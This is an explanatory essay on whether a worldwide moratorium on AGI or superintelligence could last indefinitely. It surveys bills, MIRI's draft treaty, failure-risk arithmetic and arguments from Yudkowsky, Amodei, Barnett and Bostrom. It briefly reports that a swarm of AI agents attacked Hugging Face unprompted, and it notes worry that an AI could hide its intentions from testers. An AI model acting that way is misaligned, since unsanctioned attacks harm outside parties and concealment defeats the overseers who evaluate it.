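# Could a global moratorium on advanced AI last indefinitely?

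## What a moratorium would have to do to last indefinitely

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and after that AI that does it better. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop them through a moratorium, which is an agreed stop to an activity, with or without an end date or a condition for lifting it. A moratorium written into law is a ban. A moratorium is indefinite if it has no fixed end date, though many such arrangements end anyway, and it is permanent only if it never ends. Whether a worldwide moratorium could be permanent, so that nobody ever builds the technology, is a separate question from whether it would be good policy, since someone can strongly support a ban and still expect it to collapse in fifteen years.

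The proposals do not all aim at the same technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. A law could forbid superintelligence but leave AGI legal, and such a law could last indefinitely without preventing AGI.

Developers hope to reach both by training. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until the model's outputs fit a huge body of examples or score well on set tasks. Engineers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Many plans for a moratorium would have governments set a compute threshold, meaning a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model, or on the size of the chip cluster that anyone may run unmonitored. These plans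 target compute because inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips much more easily than they can track ideas.

### Slowing down, stopping until, stopping for good

Much of the public argument conflates three requests. Some people want to slow development with checks and waiting periods, so that AGI arrives later than it otherwise would. Others want to stop development until a condition is met, such as proof of safety. How long that stop lasts depends on whether anyone meets the condition and who decides that they have. Still others want to stop permanently, in which case AGI would arrive only if the ban failed.

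Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. An open letter had just asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, which he thought was far too little. He also wrote that the permitted amount of computation had to fall over the years to offset better algorithms. He set no date or formal test for lifting the moratorium, but this was not quite a demand that it be permanent, and the draft international agreement that MIRI has since published provides for an end.

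The October 2025 statement on superintelligence explicitly calls for a stop until two conditions are met, which Lord Hunt restates in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories were unusually varied. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* names Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement probably drew such broad support partly because its conditions leave so much open. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem by 2035 and someone who thinks nobody ever will can both sign it, although the first wants a moratorium of about a decade and the second wants one that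 is, in effect, permanent. Hunt's phrase, a prohibition "for the foreseeable future", is even looser.

Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban and drafted the British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to British security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition does not depend on human-level performance. But the draft would also make it a crime to pursue "automated AI research and development", roughly AI that does a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each material stage. An AGI that matches people at essentially all cognitive work can do AI research, so it is hard to see how anyone could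 lawfully build one in Britain under this text.

The draft sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Its prohibition has no expiry date and no exit condition, meaning a stated test that someone must meet before a moratorium ends. This looks deliberate, since other powers in the draft have time limits. For example, an emergency direction to a company lapses after six months unless the home secretary renews it and gives Parliament reasons. The prohibition covers only activity with some link to the United Kingdom, so the draft would also oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to induce outsiders to join.

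In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced the plan on 3 September 2026: nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligence, and work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. The definition then moved. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, counted as superintelligence any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the wording was AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. (Both versions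 also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.)

The September summary would have outlawed AGI permanently. Without the word "match", the later wording seems to put AI that merely equals people under the temporary pause, so developers could build it once the regulator had rules and gave approval. A court might still decide that the permanent ban covers such AI, because a machine that equals people at everything would very likely beat them at most things, if only on speed. But the drafters changed their definition within three weeks, and a ban meant to last for centuries would depend on whichever definition they wrote into it.

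The companies' own proposals are mostly for slowing AI development, not stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", and on 30 November he outlined legislation to do so. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected that nothing in the outline would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. The plan is not a moratorium, and if Yoon is right, it hardly counts as a slowdown.

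OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, is closer to a conditional stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. So a leading developer considers never building it an acceptable outcome, though its proposal assumes that the limits will rise.

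A stop could last longer or shorter than these labels suggest. A conditional stop becomes permanent if nobody ever meets the condition. A "permanent" statutory ban is one with no expiry date, but a later legislature can still repeal it, and neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament can stop its successors from doing that with an ordinary law.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

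Neither bill has become law. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but the November midterm elections changed its chances somewhat. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that Democrats will hold a majority in the new Congress and that one of them wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the agenda "on day one". It leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support this. Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented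 threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Even if a majority in Congress united behind a ban, the president could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general, since he had just ordered his officials to replace the word "artificial" with "super" in government documents, but his support for AI development was clear. His own policy is much lighter than a ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

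Sobel's bill would be even harder to pass. It is a private member's bill, brought by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government will not back it, though ministers are "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Miotti counts more than 70 parliamentarians who have urged the prime minister to adopt the bill. In PoliticsHome, Sobel describes the domestic ban as half of the job and a global agreement as the other half.

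A global agreement would need China, whose published plans favour wider use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China's action plan of July 2025 calls for international governance of AI, but it covers cooperation, development and shared safety standards and does not propose a prohibition. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that at the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme. A fair number of politicians now want an indefinite worldwide moratorium, but neither of the two leading AI powers has made it policy.

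### How a moratorium ends

Even if the politics changed and the major powers signed a moratorium, it might not last. The parties could lift it deliberately, because someone had met the exit condition or because voters or rulers had changed their minds. A party could break it secretly, with a hidden data centre or an undeclared programme inside a lawful one. A party could also break it openly, by formally withdrawing or by continuing development and daring the others to respond. Or the agreement could remain in force, and every government could still support it, but cheaper technology could make it unenforceable by letting someone build AGI in a building that inspectors had no reason to visit.

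Supporters of a ban also worry that governments could lose the ability to enforce it. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, argues that governments can monitor advanced AI today because it depends on a narrow supply chain and on data centres that draw as much power as small cities. He concedes that better algorithms and more efficient chips might, within a few years, reduce the resources needed until monitoring becomes impossible. He sees this as a reason to act quickly, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban could last indefinitely, because a ban already in force would face the same problem.

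A moratorium can end in a way that its proposers would count as a success. If scientists agree in 2060 that they can build superintelligence safely, the public approves and governments lift the prohibition, the October 2025 statement will have worked as its signatories intended, but AGI will still exist. For a moratorium to be the reason that nobody ever builds AGI, it has to avoid all four endings, including this one, in every year from its adoption onward.

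### The arithmetic of lasting

The yearly failure risk is the chance that a moratorium still in force at the start of a year ends during it. Statisticians call this the hazard. Write it as h, and suppose first that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A moratorium with a 1% risk of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. If the annual risk were 0.1%, those chances would rise to 90% and 37%. That risk would be extraordinarily low for a political institution, but the moratorium would still be more likely than not to end within 700 years. With any constant annual risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time.

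A moratorium could end in several ways, and the risks add up. If lifting, secret violation, open violation and cheap technology each have a 0.25% chance of ending it in a given year, the total risk is about 1% a year. Even if diplomats eliminated three of these risks, the fourth would still give the moratorium an even chance of failing within about 280 years.

A constant risk may be the wrong assumption, of course. Old institutions sometimes seem to get sturdier as people forget that things could be otherwise. To handle a risk that changes from year to year, multiply the yearly chances of survival together as before. When h is small, 1 − h is very nearly e^(−h), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The result is

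S = exp(−H)

where H is the total accumulated risk, the sum of all the yearly risks. Permanence now comes down to a single condition on H. If the yearly risks keep adding up without limit, S goes to zero. If they add up to some finite number, however many years go by, S stays above zero and the moratorium has a real chance of lasting forever. ("Forever" can only mean as long as there are people around who could build AGI.)

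So the yearly risk of collapse has to fall, and it has to fall fast enough. A risk that falls in inverse proportion to the moratorium's age, from 10% in year 10 to 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000, doesn't fall fast enough. A moratorium on this path that has lasted 10 years has exactly an even chance of reaching year 20. If it does, it has an even chance of reaching year 40, and the same holds each time its age doubles, so its chance of surviving shrinks toward zero. In terms of the formula, the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 and so on grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. Starting from a smaller risk improves the odds of surviving each doubling, but the chance of lasting indefinitely is still zero.

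If the risk of the moratorium ending starts at 2% a year and halves every 20 years, the total accumulated risk is 0.02 × 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.58. The chance that the moratorium never ends is then exp(−0.58), or about 56%. It has a 75% chance of surviving its first 20 years and a 57% chance of surviving its first century, so nearly all of the risk comes in that century.

| Yearly failure risk | Chance of reaching year 100 | Chance of reaching year 1,000 | Chance of lasting forever |
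|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| One divided by age in years (counted from year 10) | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 2%, halving every 20 years | 57% | 56% | 56% |

The 56% chance of permanence drops to about 24% if the yearly risk of failure starts at 5% instead of 2%, or if it takes 50 years to halve instead of 20. The risk must also keep halving, to about 1 in 50,000 a year by year 200, covering every government, laboratory and change of regime on Earth. By year 400 it must be about a thousand times smaller again. If the risk ever stops falling, even at 0.01% a year, the moratorium will certainly fail eventually, though that may take thousands of years.

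The yearly risk that a moratorium fails may not fall at all. If Miotti is right about algorithms and chips, one component of that risk rises every year. A moratorium whose risk starts at 1% and doubles every 20 years has a 13% chance of reaching year 60, compared with 55% if the risk stays at 1%. Whether a moratorium lasts indefinitely depends much more on the long-run direction of the yearly risk than on its starting level, and a first decade of compliance would reveal little about that direction.

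### From "it would last" to "never"

A moratorium can prevent AGI forever only if it starts before anyone builds AGI, so the probability of "never, because of a ban" is the chance that governments adopt a worldwide ban in time, multiplied by the chance that the ban is then permanent. If the chance of adoption in time is 20%, the product is about 11% with the table's 56% chance of permanence, and 1% with a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can be optimistic about a treaty and still give "never" a very low probability. Strictly, the product should also include the chance that people could have built AGI without a ban, because if they couldn't, the ban isn't the reason AGI was never built.

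A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't give the probability that a ban will prevent it forever either. For example, if a forecaster gave an 80% chance that most experts will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, we couldn't work out that probability from the forecast alone.

The remaining 20% covers the chance that humanity holds back from building AGI, but also the chances that AGI turns out to be too hard to build this century, that a war or pandemic wrecks the economy that would have built it, and that AGI exists but experts still disagree about whether it counts. For this forecaster, then, the chance that a ban keeps AGI away until 2100 is at most 20%. That 20% would include a ban that held until 2101 and then collapsed, as well as one that held forever.

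## The view that a ban can only buy time

Some of the strongest advocates of a worldwide ban don't expect it to last. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the best-known case for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, their answer to the question "Can a monitoring regime last forever?" begins, "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed."

Yudkowsky and Soares state their "No" more firmly than the reasons for it. They write that AI research "probably can't be stopped completely", and that with enough time researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to make AI, or "perhaps" a rogue actor would eventually get round the ban. They concede that humanity could in theory stay at its present level of competence forever, but guess that this would take draconian control of what people think and do. Their answer amounts to a forecast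 that the yearly risk of failure will never fall fast enough for the ban to survive.

Research on existing language models is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban can only buy time. Scientists might come to understand these models well enough to design AI deliberately, instead of growing it through training. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a partial understanding to come long before a full one. A partial understanding would let people build much more efficient AI, but it would not be enough for alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If they are right, some of the safety research that could allow the ban to end safely would also make it easier to break.

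### What the time is for

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time a ban provides to make people smarter. They think humanity will have to get superintelligence right on the first try, whereas today's scientists learn by trial and error. So they want to use biotechnology to produce researchers who are much better at noticing their own mistakes, and who would never predict that an engineering project will finish on time unless it really will. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website, suggests that minds "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the site, says it is "very uncertain" whether this would work and recommends investing in several routes that don't rely on AI.

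The plan needs a ban that lasts for decades. A commenter on *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for another 20 to 25 years. If the necessary genetics took ten more years to develop, the ban would have to last 30 to 35 years. If the ban had a constant 2% risk of failing each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 35 years, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. A ban that is very unlikely to last indefinitely could therefore still be a reasonable bet for this purpose.

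Parents in some countries can already choose among embryos, but many countries prohibit germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. If the genetic route depended on germline editing, governments would also have to relax those prohibitions while maintaining the moratorium on advanced AI for decades.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues for human intelligence amplification as a way out once the world has "unstably delayed" AGI, but flags the perils of germline engineering and the possibility that enhanced people's values would drift. Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried about values, because enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. Even so, a generation of much cleverer people might judge the ban differently from the politicians who signed it, and some of them might find cheaper ways to build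 AI.

### The exit from MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, monitor chips and ban research towards superintelligence. The agreement would stay in force until AI development was no longer "catastrophically dangerous".

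They suggest several exit conditions. Alignment researchers would need a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need to have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and to have created a globally monitored project to continue AI development with due caution. World leaders might add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. If everything went to plan, the ban would give way to the international project, which would develop the banned technology.

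Scher and colleagues say that the details remain open to debate, and inspectors could not yet use any of these conditions as a test. The condition about a track record looks particularly hard to meet. During the ban, researchers could test their methods only on systems the agreement allowed, which would be far weaker than the systems it was meant to prevent. Scientists might reasonably disagree for a very long time about whether success with the weaker systems was good evidence that the methods would work on stronger ones. The ban would then last much longer than intended, unless governments lost patience.

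They could act on that impatience quite easily. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and the drafters want to limit the number of parties whose consent is needed to change it. This makes the agreement easier to repair when technology moves, but also easier to loosen or lift. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, spreads the power more widely, across a 15-member council. But a majority of members present and voting could change the limit on training, and with the minimum attendance of ten, six votes would be enough. A council could raise the limit again and again until little was left of the ban, without any country repealing it or breaking it. (The preamble itself promises only to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions".)

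Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary, but admit that this "may not be practical". Countries outside the agreement might build superintelligence, and so might secret state projects in countries that had joined. They add that leaders who feared a covert project might decide it was less dangerous to nullify the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. The agreement could therefore collapse even if no one had cheated.

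They argue for planning a long halt anyway, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and leaders who have prepared for a halt lasting decades can always end it early.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Yudkowsky and Soares write that time will most likely "drag humanity into the future one way or the other". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already stated a similar idea more precisely in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

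He reasons that instruments and general understanding keep improving even when scientists neglect a line of research. Eventually somebody reaches the neglected capability by an indirect route, or the direct route becomes so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". A ban on AI would likewise have to stop smaller and smaller efforts as the rest of science advanced.

The conjecture can't prove that a ban must fail, partly because it applies only if scientific and technological development in general has not effectively ceased. An ordinary AI ban would still meet that condition, because most other research would carry on. If the conjecture is true and AGI is possible, a ban on AI alone probably can't prevent AGI forever.

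Nobody has shown that Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is true. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent AI ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban is impossible is assuming what they set out to prove. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* makes a stronger claim than Bostrom's, because it covers every technological capability that physics allows rather than only "important basic" ones.

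Even if Bostrom is right, humanity might hold out against AGI for a very long time, because his conjecture sets no deadline. He also notes that people who obtain a capability need not use it, so governments might know how to build AGI and refrain. And more than one technology can supply the same capability. If the one that matters is thinking far better than today's best scientists, enhanced people might supply it, and the conjecture could hold in a world without AGI. (Enhanced people probably couldn't match software that anyone can copy a million times, though, so this may not be much of an escape.)

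### Amodei and the simple recipe

Amodei's argument is about AI in particular, and he expects a ban to fail much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and that such systems almost "emerge spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation". He thinks their creation was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented. He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would keep going.

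This is a good argument against trying to suppress an idea. A government can't make people forget a simple recipe they already know. But the recipe requires enormous amounts of "raw computation", which is what most ban proposals would control. Amodei relies on this bottleneck in the same essay, where he wants democracies to slow autocracies down "for a few years" by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. If export controls can do that to a hostile government, the simplicity of the recipe isn't enough to defeat a ban. He could reply that a few years is all such controls can achieve, but then his case depends more on how quickly the necessary computation gets cheaper and less on how simple the recipe is.

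He also says that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists. That was fair in January 2026, but an agreement like MIRI's is meant to create one. The argument that expertise is a second bottleneck is weaker, but it has some support. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

In January, Amodei saw a path only to "a slight moderation", but by September he was asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of emphasis. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. His two positions are hard to reconcile completely, but he still ruled out a halt, and he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels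 of capability.

Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because people wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave, whereas researchers can learn a lot from current models. He now shares Yudkowsky and Soares's basic reasoning that a delay is only as useful as the work people do during it, though he wants a year or two for experiments on AI and they want decades for biology. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so his, unlike theirs, can last only as long as that lead.

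Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. His group modelled the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's November outline and found that it delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a deal with China, perhaps one like MIRI's draft. But he too would end the pause once people know "with high confidence" how to build such systems safely.

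### Whether "never" would be a loss

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims. The first is that a ban will fail. The second, at least when applied to a permanent ban, is that never building advanced AI would be a great loss. Someone could accept only the second, expecting a ban to hold for centuries and considering that a tragedy.

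Bostrom's case for the second claim comes from his work on existential risk, in which he counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe alongside extinction. He argues that if humanity survived but never reached technological maturity, it would miss nearly all the good lives and achievements its future could have contained. Yudkowsky and Soares would also think it "a poor choice" to keep humanity at its present level, even if doing so required no repression, because they want our descendants to be free to change themselves and explore the stars. Amodei's reasons are more personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

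How much humanity would lose by never building AGI depends on whether it could reach a similar future by other means. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that humanity must either race ahead with AI or fade out on one planet, and they believe other routes lead to a future just as good. If enhanced people could achieve most of what Bostrom has in mind, a permanent ban on AGI might set humanity back centuries without depriving it of its whole future. Bostrom also cautions that greater technological capability doesn't necessarily make the world better.

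The size of the loss affects how long a ban lasts because it shapes what the ban's own supporters want, though it isn't evidence that anyone will break the ban. A ban needs people who will defend it when others grow impatient, and many of this one's defenders have already said they want it to end eventually. They won't all decide at the same time that the conditions for lifting it have been met, so the ban could lose its majority as soon as the least worried of them are satisfied.

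## The view that only a police state could keep a ban in force

A moratorium could also last longer than its supporters want. In September 2023, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, held an online debate about pausing AI. In his contribution, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that governments might start a pause and never be willing to end it. He also argued that a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he said he was uncertain about this.

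Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions, with no fixed expiry date, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. If it would otherwise have spread in 2030 and an open-ended law delayed it until 2041, that law would count even if it collapsed the next day, so his estimate is not the chance that AGI never arrives. Barnett considered a pause that lasts for centuries, but he didn't find it "particularly plausible".

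### How a pause could harden

Governments might write an open-ended ban into law because they feared AI in general, as many have done with human cloning. Or they might keep extending a pause meant to be short. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a programme to close all its nuclear plants. Regulators might also make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990, and Barnett thinks this is partly because regulators could keep tightening requirements without any obvious limit.

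The German case supports Barnett less than it seems to, because Germany already had a strong movement that wanted the plants closed for good. An AI pause would become permanent in the same way only if a similar group were ready to take it over. Barnett thinks people who fear for their jobs or simply prefer things as they are might be such a group. He also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. He doesn't estimate which outcome is more common.

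Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. Many supporters of a pause worry that an AI could hide its intentions from the people testing it. If the law required proof, Barnett doubts that any company could supply it within decades, "or perhaps even centuries", without a breakthrough in reading what goes on inside a model. MIRI's exit conditions require a track record and a consensus instead, which would be easier to achieve than proof but still very difficult.

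Lifting the pause would also look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted. Chips would presumably keep improving, so developers could train far more powerful models as soon as governments let them. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. A government that expected a sudden jump in capabilities might extend the pause again or lift it very slowly.

David Manheim, who argued for a strong regulator in the same debate, accepted part of this. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Manheim as "mostly convinced" that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But Manheim didn't believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant.

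### Why keeping it would take force

Barnett thinks some country would eventually break the pause, no matter how reluctant governments were to lift it. He compares AI with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would collect more revenue if every country kept a high minimum tax on capital, but a country that sets a low rate attracts capital from the others. Tax havens have therefore survived repeated international attempts to end them. The reward for defecting from an AI moratorium could be much larger, perhaps enough to make the defector richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.

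A tax haven doesn't risk killing its own citizens, though, and a government that believed superintelligence would do so might not want it. Barnett's comparison works best for governments that don't share the fears behind the ban. To make them comply, he thinks the world would need very strong global coordination, "probably a world government", and perhaps a war against the countries that refused to join.

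Barnett's case for surveillance rests on the falling cost of training AI. He infers from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain performs that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. (A brain doing 10^15 operations a second would perform that many in about 30 years.) In 2023 that much computation cost around $1 million. Today's methods are evidently not that efficient, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, and isn't human-level AI. But if methods did become that efficient, and the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the $1 million training run would cost about $1,000 after 25 years.

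Governments could try to keep chips expensive. Barnett supposes that an international ban on the technology raises the cost of producing them by 1,000%, to eleven times the original level. If computing costs halve every T years, the time it takes to undo a rise by a factor of k is

t = T × log₂(k)

Barnett says that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. About 3.5 halvings would cancel the elevenfold rise, which at those rates would take about 7 to 10 years. A hundredfold rise would last only 13 to 20 years. However high governments pushed the price, it would eventually fall back to its original level, and each further tenfold increase would delay that by only another 7 to 10 years or so.

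This assumes that chips would keep improving at the old pace after a ban made them eleven times as expensive. That seems unlikely, since chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and the ban would presumably destroy much of their market.

Barnett's argument about algorithms is harder to dismiss. He cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If methods for building AGI improved as quickly, they would cancel the elevenfold rise after about two and a half years. A handful of people can find a better algorithm through small experiments and share it in a paper. To stop them, governments would have to monitor researchers worldwide and suppress what most people consider free speech. And because anyone could copy an AGI cheaply, perhaps onto ordinary consumer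 devices, governments would have to catch almost every one.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett's police state has to stop governments from defecting and stop individuals from building AGI on their own. Bostrom had already separated these two problems in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably catch individuals or small groups preparing something illegal, and they can't reliably solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

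Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. To survive in such a world, he thinks, states might need to watch everybody all the time. In his illustration, each citizen wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. If the computers flag something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1% of global output. (The tags rely on AI to interpret the recordings, so an AI ban enforced this way would have to spare the AI that enforced it.)

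He doesn't recommend any of this. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and he doesn't judge whether mass surveillance or world government would be good overall.

Bostrom says that restricting access to materials and equipment works very well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere. So as long as training an AGI takes thousands of specialised chips, governments can enforce a ban by controlling the chips, without monitoring everyone. They would need something like the freedom tag only when a home computer was enough. But he also warns that such a system would take many years to build, so governments would have to start on it while the ban still appeared to be working without it.

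Even then, a world government might not be necessary. Bostrom notes that one superpower able to impose its rules on everyone else would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected a pause to collapse before governments built a police state to enforce it, so tyranny matters less in her argument than in Barnett's. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some level of global tyranny. She expected a realistic pause to leave some countries out. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in those countries over the internet, training hardware would become cheaper and smaller, and progress outside the pause would limit how long the participating countries could maintain it.

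Manheim replied that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. He's right, and that record counts against the fear of tyranny. It gives less reason to think a ban would last indefinitely, because a treaty can do some good and still fail to stop somebody from building AGI.

### Too durable and too fragile

Barnett worries that a ban might last too long, and also that it can't last without extraordinary force. Both claims can be true if they apply to different periods. The first requires a delay of only a little over ten years, while the second is about pauses of more than a few decades. Between those points, habit and caution might keep the ban going while AGI still required a huge and conspicuous data centre.

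The risk that governments deliberately lift the ban might fall as they got used to it, while the risk that someone breaks it rose as training got cheaper. Cheaper computing contributes to both trends, because it produces the overhang that makes governments afraid to lift the ban and also helps anyone who wants to break it. The total risk would eventually rise unless governments used more and more force to enforce the ban.

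Barnett's examples of hardening also concern laws that can last despite exceptions. Germany's nuclear phase-out can last as long as Germans want it to, even though France runs dozens of reactors. A moratorium meant to prevent AGI fails once anyone anywhere builds it, even if the moratorium remains law for another century.

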